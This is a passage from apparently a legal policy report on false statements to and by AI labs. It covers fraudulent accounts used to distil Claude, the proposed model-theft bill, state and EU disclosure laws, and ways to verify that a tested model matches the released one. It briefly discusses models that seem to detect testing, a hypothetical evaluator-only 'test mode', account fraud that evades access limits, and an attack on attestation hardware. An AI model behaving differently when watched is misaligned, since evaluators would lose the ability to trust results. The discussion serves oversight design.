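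The person who signs declares only that the answers are accurate to the best of his knowledge and belief after reasonable enquiry. A company can therefore break the contract through an honest mistake even though its signatory has not lied. Drafters of a criminal offence would do better to follow the signatory's declaration than the company's guarantee.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* contains nearly the same terms. Applicants must be able to prove who they are, which institution they belong to and that they have authority to apply, and their research must fit the institution's mission. They can also attest that the institution has a named person who watches for misuse by insiders. GPT-Rosalind, a specialised OpenAI biology model, requires a separate application. Anthropic's cyber programme, by contrast, leaves the company's biology filters in place at every level.

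OpenAI can change its biology terms by posting a new version, so a crime that depended on them would probably face the objection the judge raised in *Drew*.

### Identity, employer and purpose

An identity check shows that a person exists and that his face matches his document. It doesn't show who will use the account or what job he has, and both labs refuse employee badges as identification. For large customers, the labs leave much of this checking to the company. Anthropic lets an organisation with Red Team Access admit up to 75 people from the team named in its application, and the organisation attests that it has run background checks on them.

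Evidence about an employer is more varied. A registration number shows that a company exists, but in many countries anyone can look up a real company's number. An email account at the company's domain connects the applicant to it more closely. Anthropic also wants sources that its reviewers can check, such as a public registry or a certifying body's directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. A testing firm can qualify with an accreditation from an outside body, which shows that somebody has examined the firm's competence but doesn't show that a client has agreed to a particular test.

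The reviewers have limited time. Anthropic now aims to finish reviews in two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, though heavy demand has been slowing the Red Team reviews.

A user's purpose is harder to check, even after the work has begun. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It includes five cases of biological research that could have helped someone develop a weapon, according to Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. In one case from May, a scientist wanted help with a grant application for experiments on the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus.

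The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* reports that the scientists had got around Anthropic's regional limits and tried to "obfuscate the purpose of their research". Anthropic banned the accounts but did not name the scientists or their institutions, partly because it was unsure what they were trying to do.

Anthropic could not tell from the scientists' requests whether they were working on a weapon, but it was much more confident that they had hidden their location. An offence of lying to a lab would therefore cover conduct the lab could document, even when nobody could prove an intent to cause harm. However, it would also cover a scientist with a harmless project who lied about her location because Claude was not sold in her country. Prosecutors would have to tell the two cases apart using the same uncertain evidence.

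### Copying models through false accounts

The largest known use of false accounts was for distillation, which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, and Anthropic calls this legitimate. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude without permission, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with the model. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek.

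The accounts averaged about 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could reach in a few weeks. Few would have stood out if examined individually. Much of the traffic came through resellers, who ran large networks of accounts and replaced the ones Anthropic closed. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of unrelated customers.

Anthropic found the campaigns by spotting enormous numbers of requests with nearly the same wording, sent from accounts that paid in the same way and were active at the same times. Internet addresses and other technical records helped it connect each campaign to a company, and in DeepSeek's case to particular researchers. Anthropic caught MiniMax while the copying was still under way. MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of its release.

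Anthropic worked out who was behind the accounts, but the false details delayed this until millions of exchanges had taken place. It has since tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and startups, the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. All three depend on a claim about status, and a claim to be a student or a young company is harder to check than a name. Anthropic reported these findings itself, and it has a commercial interest in them. It has also long supported export controls on chips.

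Other American companies and the government have since made similar allegations. OpenAI told a House committee in February that DeepSeek employees had found ways round its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' outputs, according to Just Security, an online law and policy journal. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI.

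The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports the agencies' allegations against each company. Among them are that DeepSeek had run organised campaigns since late 2024 against models from four American developers, and that Z.AI had taken billions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process) from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by the middle of 2026. The alleged methods included fraudulent accounts and a grey market of resellers. The agencies described distillation as the core of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", as quoted by CyberScoop. They wrote that the campaigns had gone ahead "likely with Chinese government awareness".

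The agencies also suggested that labs could subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, while informing legitimate researchers. This would make the copied data less useful, but an honest customer whom the lab wrongly suspected would also get worse answers and would not know to complain. A person whom the FBI wrongly stops from buying a gun at least knows it and can appeal.

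China's commerce ministry rejected the advisory the next day, calling its accusations groundless, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). A spokesperson said that distillation was a common and neutral technique, that some American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models, and that China would take "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. The foreign ministry described the advisory as unfounded accusations and smears, Stan (2026) reports in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment.

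Much of the ministry's argument is about whether distillation is wrong, and Anthropic partly agrees with it on that question. Xinhua's report contains no answer to the allegation that the companies used false accounts. Distillation and the use of false accounts are separate issues, because a company can do either without the other, but American legislators have tended to treat them together.

### The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act

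Two Republican congressmen, Bill Huizenga and John Moolenaar, introduced H.R. 8283 in April 2026. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) defines a "model extraction attack" as the unauthorised extraction of a closed model's capabilities in order to build or improve another model. At least one of these conditions must also apply:

- The queries get round access controls, identity checks or geographic limits.
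- Someone makes the queries "through fraudulent, misrepresented, or unauthorized credentials".
- The queries break terms that specifically forbid using the model's outputs to develop another model.

A false credential is enough to satisfy the definition, but the third condition can also cover someone who gave a real name and paid the bill. Officials could infer the purpose of the queries from their volume, coordination between accounts, or how well their timing matched another model's development. Anthropic used this kind of evidence against MiniMax, comparing MiniMax's traffic with its published product plans.

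The bill also covers the resellers. It defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally creates, sells or otherwise supplies accounts that let barred foreign users past a lab's location limits. It exempts services that disguise a user's location so that people in China, Russia and similar countries can reach the internet to express themselves freely.

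Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State would have to assess who had carried out these attacks and who had sold the accounts. The State Department would publish the attackers' names on a website for up to five years. A committee of officials would vote on whether to put attackers and account sellers on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The president could also choose to freeze their American assets. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* defends this discretion, arguing that a threat the president can postpone or withdraw gives him something to bargain with.

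None of these provisions makes it a crime to lie to a lab. The bill's criminal penalties apply to people who violate the sanctions, such as an American company that keeps doing business with a firm whose assets the president has frozen. The measures are aimed at foreign people and entities, so they would not cover an American who opened a thousand accounts under invented names to copy Claude. They also would not cover a hacker who lied to get an exploit, wherever he lived, because he is not trying to build another model.

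The bill also covers more than lying. Suppose a doctoral student in Toronto pays for an account under her own name and trains a small model on the answers, against the lab's terms. She has deceived nobody, but the third condition could make her work a model extraction attack, and the definition of "entity of concern" includes any foreign person, from any country, who carries one out. Officials would probably ignore her, but the bill wouldn't require them to.

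A similar objection is the main one in Maldonado's *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, an article from the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. Maldonado supports the bill but thinks federal sanctions should not depend on private contracts, which differ between companies, change often and forbid much that is harmless. Maldonado asks Congress to explicitly protect open-source development, academic research and legitimate security testing, and also asks for a public summary of the evidence behind each listing, because that evidence would probably come from the AI companies themselves.

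Maldonado would define the forbidden conduct as intentional account fraud combined with a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. The bill would then no longer cover the student, and it would make lying central to the violation. It would still be a sanctions law against foreigners, so a separate offence would have to cover Americans who lie for the same purpose.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill unanimously on 22 April 2026. According to Just Security, it might then move forward as part of the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed it when Maldonado wrote in July. It needs to pass the full House and the Senate and be signed by the president.

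### Export controls on Anthropic's models

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI that disclaimed any intention to create mandatory licences for new models. Ten days later the Commerce Department restricted models directly by applying export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, and Anthropic had to withdraw them from public access. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls the step unprecedented. The centre regularly criticises the administration but accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate.

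It is unclear how the order treated foreign nationals living in the United States. American export law generally treats the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign national as an export to that person's home country, even within the United States. If the order extended that principle to the use of a model, Anthropic would have needed to know each user's citizenship as well as location. Its identity checks applied to only a few uses at the time, and they accept a driving licence, which usually doesn't show citizenship. Withdrawing the models from everybody may have been the only quick way to comply.

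Turner reports in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the government later lifted the controls and Anthropic prepared to restore global access to Fable 5. In the meantime, at the government's request, OpenAI had limited its 26 June release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. The administration cleared a general release on 8 July.

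Anthropic now reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. It is uncertain whether the June controls led to this joint review. They did not cause Anthropic's identity checks, which had started two months before the controls.

Government involvement of this kind could make it a federal crime to lie on an application. Section 1001 can apply even when a private company collects the form, as Yermian's employer did, and officials who help decide an application for Specialized Access may receive its false answers. Prosecutors would still need to show that an agency had authority to act in the matter, which is less obvious for a joint review than for a security clearance. Export controls would help prosecutors more. While a model is under such controls, a customer's false statement about his location could violate section 764.2(g) if the lab repeats it to the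 Commerce Department.

Applicants for Defense Access or Daybreak Blue mostly deal with the lab alone, so the same lie about a job could be a federal crime at the highest level of access but only a breach of contract at the lowest. This is strange, but it is roughly what one would expect if the government takes part only where the danger is greatest.

### A false claim to test a hospital's security

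Suppose a man wants to break into a hospital's network and tells a lab that he is the hospital's security tester. He could apply to Anthropic as an individual and honestly pass the identity check with his own passport. But individuals can get only Defense Access, which covers bug hunting and research they do for themselves but does not cover client work or writing exploits.

To get more, he has to apply as the hospital. Anthropic would expect an account with the hospital's email domain, the hospital's registration number, proof that it has a security programme, and the name, size and leader of its testing team. It would also want evidence of the team's skill, such as professional certificates. Some of this information is public and shows only that the hospital is real. The email account and the team leader's name are more useful because they give the lab somebody at the hospital to contact.

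If an applicant claims to be an outside contractor, Anthropic's rules require his testing firm to apply in its own name. A small firm without an accreditation needs a business registration at least a year old, so a consultancy invented last month should fail. The firm also needs public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference.

The check on permission is the weakest part. Anthropic requires an in-house team to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test beforehand. It does not list the written approval among the documents the team must send, so a liar can easily give a false confirmation. A reviewer could call the hospital's public main number and ask whether it employs the applicant to attack its network. The expense would be modest for a few hundred high-risk applicants, but making such calls for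 everyone who wants help with a bug would be impractical.

If the lab calls the hospital and the hospital has never heard of him, the lab can refuse his application, close his account, warn the hospital and report him to the police. If it refused the application but left his account open, the penalty would be small, because he would keep access to the general models and could apply again after seven days.

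Warning other labs is harder. Just Security reports that American developers share less information about distillation than they might because they are unsure what antitrust law lets competitors exchange. Their lawyers might also hesitate to share a list of dishonest applicants, and the list would need careful handling anyway because an innocent person could end up on it.

If the lab discovers the lie after letting him in, it has more options. It can withdraw his access and search the data that programme members must let it retain. It can also tell him in writing not to come back, which would strengthen a later case under computer-access law if he returned under another name. It could sue him for breach of contract, but if he has no money, a lawsuit would achieve little beyond publicity.

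Under current criminal law, it is unclear what the police could charge him with at this stage. He has not touched the hospital's computers, so he has not hacked anything. To convict someone of an attempted crime, American courts generally require a substantial step towards it, and an application form probably isn't one. Wire fraud is the most plausible charge, but his lawyer would dispute whether access to the model was property and whether the lie concerned an essential part of the bargain.

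If he had used the identity of a real person, such as a hospital's head of testing, to commit wire fraud, 18 U.S.C. 1028A would add two years to his sentence, but prosecutors would first have to prove the wire fraud. If he had submitted a forged passport, they could charge that separately without proving anything about the model or the hospital.

A narrow offence of lying to obtain a restricted capability would remove most of these arguments if its listed questions included whether the applicant had permission to test a system. Prosecutors would produce the form, his answer, and a hospital witness to say that nobody had given him permission. They would not have to prove that the lab had believed him, what the access was worth, or that he planned an attack, so the police could act on the day of the phone call.

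The offence should not cover a real hospital tester whose manager told her to go ahead but had no authority to do so. Her answer on the form would be false, but she would not have known that. The lab would still be entitled to suspend her access until the hospital had resolved the matter.

The most awkward case is a tester who leaves the hospital and keeps her access. OpenAI's terms require the customer, here the hospital, to report changes to the information on the form promptly and in writing, much as the export regulations require a buyer to report a change of plan. A legislature could also make it a crime not to report such changes. But hospitals forget to remove former employees from many systems, and making each oversight a possible offence would give them a reason not to apply. If access expired unless the hospital confirmed its list of testers every few months, most former staff would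 lose it. Each confirmation would also be a new signed statement, and anyone who knowingly made a false one could be charged with lying.

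## What AI developers tell evaluators and regulators

When a regulator or evaluator wants to know how dangerous a model is, the lab has to answer its questions. The lab usually knows far more than the people asking, and an honest answer can delay a release worth a lot of money. Three American states and the European Union now have laws that fine developers for false or misleading answers, but none of these provisions makes the lie a crime.

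### California, New York and Illinois

California acted first, through its Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", which have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and puts heavier duties on those with revenues above $500 million a year. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a biological attack or a model escaping its developer's control.

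With each new model, a large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments and say how much outside evaluators were involved. It sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. All frontier developers must report serious safety incidents to that office within 15 days.

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models or its management of that risk. A large developer also must not mislead anyone about whether it is following its framework. The clause does not specify an audience, so on a natural reading it covers a blog post or an email to a private evaluator as well as a report to the state. Section 1001 and the export rules generally apply only to lies that concern or reach the federal government.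 Patrick Thompson's defence, that his words were misleading but true, would not help a developer under SB 53.

The law exempts only statements that were both made in good faith and reasonable in the circumstances. A chief executive who sincerely repeats a false safety claim could therefore break the law if believing it was unreasonable. The state does not have to prove that anyone knew the claim was false.

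SB 53 sets a civil fine of up to $1 million per violation, and only California's Attorney General can sue. The penalty section mentions only large developers, so a company with revenues of $400 million is forbidden to mislead people about catastrophic risk but faces no fine under SB 53 if it does. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, late amendments added the good-faith exception and reduced the maximum fine from $10 million. Under the lower maximum, the fine for a single lie is at most 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue.

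New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has a nearly identical clause, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The version the governor signed in December 2025 covered only knowing falsehoods in documents produced under the Act, though it also covered omissions, the National Law Review reported. The amendments of March 2026 dropped the word "knowingly" and extended the ban beyond those documents. They also cut the maximum fines by nine-tenths, so that a first violation now costs a developer at most $1 million and later ones at most $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

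New York also assigns this checking to an experienced regulator, the state's Department of Financial Services. An office there will collect incident reports, which are due within 72 hours, and can write its own rules. Large developers must file a statement identifying their owners and contacts, and the department can fine them $1,000 a day for failing to correct false information in it.

Illinois followed in July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeats California's clause almost word for word, including the good-faith exception. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the act's maximum fines are the same as New York's. The act takes effect in January 2027, but large developers do not need a published framework until 2028.

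From 2028, developers covered by the Illinois law will also have to hire an independent auditor every year. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) call this a significant step beyond the other two states in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required audits starting in 2030, to give the small AI auditing industry time to grow. The legislature removed that requirement.

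The Illinois auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must provide all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published, but it may make the auditor read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. The lead auditor signs the findings, but the audit provisions do not require an officer of the developer to sign a certificate like those public companies file. They also contain no specific ban on misleading the auditor comparable to the SEC's Rule 13b2-2. The general clause should cover most lies to the auditor, since the audit is about the developer's framework and its management of catastrophic risk.

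Finding auditors may be the harder problem. Latham & Watkins point out that financial auditors may not understand AI safety, while AI safety researchers may lack auditing experience or independence from the industry.

### The European clauses

The EU AI Act has two clauses of this kind. One of them, Article 99(5), covers "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" that a company gives in reply to a request from a national authority or a notified body. Notified bodies are organisations, often private companies, that governments authorise to certify products. They mainly assess AI in regulated products such as medical devices, and some biometric systems, so an ordinary chatbot would never go to one.

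Article 101 covers general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT, which the European Commission supervises directly. The Commission can demand documents and information, and can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. It can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently gives it a wrong, incomplete or misleading answer, or that refuses access for an evaluation. Its requests must mention these fines, much as the gun buyer's form warns that a false answer is a felony.

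| Clause | Whom the developer must not mislead | Maximum fine | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Anyone, about catastrophic risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Anyone, about catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois | Anyone, about catastrophic risk | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU, Article 99(5) | A national authority or notified body that asked | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025 |
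| EU, Article 101 | The Commission, when it asks | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2026 |

For a lab with a turnover of €20 billion, the two European maximum fines are €200 million and €600 million. But the European clauses generally apply only to answers to official requests, so a lab that volunteers a false claim in a press release could break California's clause without breaking either European one.

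### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have brought a public case under any of these clauses by early December 2026. Only the Californian and European clauses are in force, and the European Commission gained the power to fine model providers in August. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). The state is also investigating xAI, but over sexually explicit images made without people's consent, not statements about catastrophic risk.

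The closest thing to a test case came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI denied this, arguing that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards applied only to models that could also work autonomously for long periods. Labs write their own frameworks under SB 53, so they can make a false statement of compliance harder to prove by keeping the framework vague.

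*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains the thinking behind SB 53. Labs hold much of the expertise, so the law relies on them to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The report says that California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models. Until it does, outside groups or employees will probably expose most of the false statements that come to light. SB 53 protects staff who assess safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General, but it gives them no share of the fine, whereas the False Claims Act gives whistleblowers at federal contractors a share.

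### Proposals in Congress

President Biden's 2023 order on AI, since revoked, relied mainly on the Defense Production Act to make developers report their safety test results (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, 2024, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*). A lie in one of those reports could have been a crime under section 1001.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill sponsored by Jay Obernolte and dated July 2026, would permanently require each developer to publish a report on every new model. The developer could not knowingly make an inaccurate statement or "convey a false impression" about any subject the report must cover. The fine would be up to $1 million for each day a violation continues, so a false report left online for a month could lead to a fine of $30 million. The bill also copies the state laws' exception for statements made reasonably and in good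 faith, but the exception adds little here because hardly anyone could knowingly mislead people in good faith.

The largest developers would also have to hire an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess them at least every six months. This would apply to developers that had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The organisation would send its report to the department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would then file a response, and a material misrepresentation or omission in it would bring the same daily fine.

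The bill has no express clause on lying to the verification organisation during its work. A developer must give the organisation timely access to records, staff and systems, and can be fined for refusing. It is less clear how the bill applies to an engineer who gives access and then lies about what the records show. Prosecutors could try section 1001, because the organisation's findings go to a federal department, as the answers on Yermian's security questionnaire did. Adding a sentence to the bill modelled on Rule 13b2-2 would be simpler.

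The organisation would also have little to fear from a lawsuit if a lab deceived it. Victims of a catastrophe could sue only for death or serious injury caused by the organisation's willful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. The greater danger is losing its licence, which the department must generally revoke if models the organisation verified turn out not to be acceptably safe.

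The bill's only prison sentence, of up to ten years, is for willfully violating an emergency order to suspend or restrict a model. The bill itself punishes lies only with fines, though section 1001 would still cover a lie told directly to the department.

The bill would also stop states from enforcing their own disclosure, auditing and incident-reporting requirements on developers for catastrophic risks. That would probably displace the much broader false-statement clause in California's SB 53. A lab's chief executive who knowingly misled a conference audience about a model's dangers could violate SB 53 today, but the statement would fall outside the filings that the FRONTIER Act covers. General consumer-protection laws would still apply, and the Federal Trade Commission could still act against deceptive commercial claims.

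Anthropic has offered Congress its own draft bill, which would let the government block a release that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). It is unclear whether the draft has a separate penalty for false statements. Under such a law, officials would base their decision largely on what the lab told them, so its answers would be material.

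In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would put evaluators inside labs. An evaluator working there could watch a test, question the engineer who ran it, and might notice a new model on the company's servers. She would still depend on the lab for access, and after a year she might be reluctant to accuse people she works with.

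### Volkswagen's test mode

A developer can also deceive an evaluator by designing the product to behave differently when tested. Volkswagen sold about 590,000 diesel cars in the United States with software that detected the government's laboratory emissions test. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

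A carmaker needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency before it can sell a car, and its application must describe any software that reduces the effect of the pollution controls. Volkswagen did not disclose that its software had a test mode. Without the disclosure rule, the company could have argued that every result it submitted was accurate, because the cars did produce those figures in the laboratory.

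Researchers from West Virginia University found the difference by putting measuring equipment in the cars and driving them on ordinary roads, and published their results in 2014. For more than a year afterwards, Volkswagen employees gave regulators false technical explanations. The company admitted the truth in September 2015, when regulators were threatening not to certify its new models.

In 2017 Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three felonies and paid a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. One count was conspiracy to defraud the United States, commit wire fraud and violate the Clean Air Act. Another was obstruction of justice, because employees had destroyed documents. The third was a customs offence, importing cars using false statements about whether they met the emissions limits. Oliver Schmidt, who had handled Volkswagen's dealings with American regulators, was sentenced to seven years in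 prison.

A lab could build a test mode too, by making a model refuse dangerous requests only when they come from an evaluator's account. The evaluator could check for this by sending some requests from accounts the lab doesn't know about, which is roughly what the researchers did on the road.

Developers have reported that some models appear to recognise when they are being tested without having been programmed to, as the diesel engines were. A lab could therefore sincerely but wrongly state that its test results reflect how the model normally behaves. This would be a lie only if its staff knew better. If they had seen signs of the problem and left them out of the report, the statement would be misleading, which is enough to violate the state laws.

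### Mark Forkner and the aviation evaluators

Mark Forkner, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 MAX, dealt with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) group that decides how much training pilots need for a new aircraft. The MAX had new software, known as MCAS, that could push the nose down without the pilot's input. The evaluators understood that MCAS would operate only in rare, high-speed conditions.

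In November 2016 Forkner saw the MCAS software operate at low speed in a simulator. He wrote to a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingally)". Prosecutors said he then kept the change from the evaluators, and that two months later he asked them to delete MCAS from their report on the grounds that it operated far outside normal flight. They deleted it, and the pilots' manuals did not mention it. Two MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019 after MCAS activated wrongly, killing 346 people.

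A grand jury indicted Forkner in October 2021 on two counts of fraud involving aircraft parts and four of wire fraud. Judge Reed O'Connor dismissed the aircraft parts counts before trial, ruling that MCAS was software and so not a "part" under the statute. The wire fraud counts alleged that Forkner had deceived the evaluators to obtain money from airlines, which bought the aircraft without knowing about the change. In March 2022 a Texas jury acquitted him of all four after deliberating for less than two hours.

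His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers never told him they had expanded the system, that the simulator was malfunctioning, and that he was a scapegoat. Jurors do not give reasons, so the verdict may reflect any of these arguments. Boeing had already admitted, in a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, that two of its technical pilots deceived the evaluators. A company can make that admission even when it would be hard to prove which employee knew what.

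Prosecutors did not charge Forkner under section 1001, although he had dealt directly with a federal agency. Under that charge, the jury would not have had to consider what the airlines had lost, but prosecutors would still have had to show that he knew his statements were false. A charge based on his silence would also have required a legal duty to correct his earlier statements. AI legislation could impose such a duty on anyone who makes a statement to an evaluator, as the export regulations do for buyers of chips. The legislation should also expressly cover models, their weights and the software around them, so that judges don't have to decide whether a model counts as a "part".

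### When the lab releases a different model

Suppose a lab gives evaluators a model in March, and they find that it cannot break into a well-defended company network. The lab trains the model for another month, which makes it much better at hacking, and releases that version in May. Before the release, the lab's head of safety writes to the evaluators, "The model you tested is the one we are releasing."

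A similar case with lower stakes happened in public in April 2025, when Meta announced a high ranking for its Llama 4 Maverick model on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Meta had submitted an "experimental chat version", as its announcement mentioned, but released a different one. The released version came 32nd when the site tested it. Meta's description was literally true, but many readers still took the ranking to be for the model they could download.

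When the evaluator is a private firm under contract, the head of safety's email is probably a breach of that contract if the lab had promised to submit the release version. The evaluator could withdraw its report or sue, but it would struggle to show a loss because it has earned its fee. Section 1001 almost certainly does not apply, because no federal agency is involved. Prosecutors could consider wire fraud, though they would have a better case if the victims were customers who paid for the model because of the report. A confidentiality clause might stop the evaluator from telling anybody about the lie, and California's whistleblower protections cover a developer's employees, not outside firms.

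Since June 2026 the US government has offered a voluntary review of new frontier models, according to Latham & Watkins. If the email went to officials running such a review, section 1001 would probably apply. The lab could object that the review was voluntary and that the agency had no power to stop the release. But in *United States v. Rodgers* (1984) the Supreme Court held that an agency needs only a statutory basis for requesting the information, not the power to make a binding decision. The lie also looks material, since the officials would presumably have tested the new version if they had known about it.

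The government would still have to prove that the head of safety knew her statement was false. If the engineers had not told her about the extra month of training, she made an honest mistake. If she had sent no email and the lab had released a different model without comment, there might be no false statement. The tester should therefore ask the lab to identify the release version in writing and to report any later change.

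Under California's SB 53, the state would not have to prove that she knew her claim was false. The law covers her email about managing the risk of cyberattacks if that risk is catastrophic as the statute defines it. If she was mistaken, the dispute would be over whether she was reasonable, which would be hard for the lab to argue if it kept no reliable record of which version it sent to whom. The lab might do better by arguing that the change was immaterial, since labs adjust their models constantly and not every adjustment matters, but that argument should fail here because the extra training changed the answer to the evaluators' main question. The Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for the email, and perhaps another $1 million if the published report on the model repeated the claim.

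An EU notified body would be involved only if the model went into a product that needs outside certification, such as a device that helps doctors diagnose cancer. If the notified body had asked which version the device would use, the lab's answer was incorrect, and Article 99(5) allows a fine of up to 1 percent of worldwide turnover. If nobody asked, the clause does not apply. Authorities do not have to prove intent, but they must consider whether the conduct was intentional or negligent when they set the fine. For the general-purpose model itself, the Commission would have to ask the question and could then use Article 101.

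Outside California, the private evaluator has the weakest legal protection of the four, though it may have done the most thorough testing. A legislature could easily strengthen that protection by extending a rule like 13b2-2 to any evaluation that a lab cites in a filing to a regulator.

### Checking the model instead of the statement

A computer can answer much of the question of whether two models are the same, unlike most questions that gatekeepers ask. The simplest method uses a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from a file. Changing a single number in the weights produces a completely different string, and nobody can work back from the string to the weights. The lab could give the evaluator the hash of the version it submitted. An inspector could later calculate the hash of the version on the lab's servers and compare the two.

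The inspector still has to know that the file she is hashing is the one that answers customers. Christoph Schnabl and colleagues (2025) address this in *Attestable Audits*. Their system uses a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. The audit works roughly as follows:

1. The lab loads its encrypted model into the sealed area, and the auditor loads its encrypted test questions and the code that runs them. Neither side sees the other's material.
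2. The hardware calculates hashes of everything that it has loaded.
3. It runs the test and produces a signed certificate linking the score to those hashes.
4. When the lab later serves customers from another sealed area, their software can ask for a fresh certificate and check that the model's hash matches the audited one.

The researchers built a prototype and ran common benchmarks on one of Meta's Llama 3.1 models. The March and May versions would have different hashes, so anyone who checked would know that the audit did not cover the released model, without needing the head of safety's email.

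The certificate is only as reliable as the sealed hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail. It lets someone with physical access to a server and less than $1,000 of equipment extract secret keys from current Intel and AMD processors and forge certificates. Labs and their cloud providers have physical access to their own servers, so an audit would need either machines in a building that somebody else controls or inspections for tampering.

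Ordinary engineering can also cause mismatches. Labs compress models to make them cheaper to run, which changes the hash even if the model behaves almost identically. If every change required a new audit, labs would either stop improving their models or stop taking mismatches seriously. A regulator would need a rule on which changes count, much as SB 53 requires a new report only for a "substantially modified" model. The hash also covers only what was loaded. If a lab tested a model with a filter that blocks dangerous requests and deployed it without one, the model's hash would still match unless the filter was part of the sealed system.

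An evaluator can do a rougher check without the lab's cooperation. It keeps a set of prompts and the submitted model's answers, sends the same prompts to the public version, and tests whether both sets of answers plausibly come from the same model. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to Llama models that various companies offered online. In 11 of 31 cases, the answers differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published. Compression or a changed setting could explain a difference without any lie, but the results show an evaluator where to ask questions. The evaluator can run the test from ordinary accounts, which a lab cannot easily distinguish from those of other customers.

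None of these methods can find a model that the lab has not submitted or released. A regulator that wants to know whether a lab is using a stronger model internally can ask the lab, compare its computing use with the models it has declared, or wait for an employee to speak up. An inspector can confirm a hash in minutes, but has to rely on the signer's honesty when a lab states that it has no more capable model.

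## What makes these offences work or fail

Every gatekeeper has to trust some answers it cannot check, and a penalty for lying matters most for those. To enforce the penalty, prosecutors need a record of the lie, a reason to bring the case and a defendant they can reach.

The table compares the regimes on these points. Its last row includes a recent lawsuit that Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) describe in *Law at the Speed of AI*. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 after several alleged cyberattacks involving the company's models and agents. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested powerful models without adequate safeguards and made misleading public statements about safety.

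| Who answers, and to whom | What the gatekeeper can check at once | What record remains | Who can bring a case | How often | Is the liar within reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
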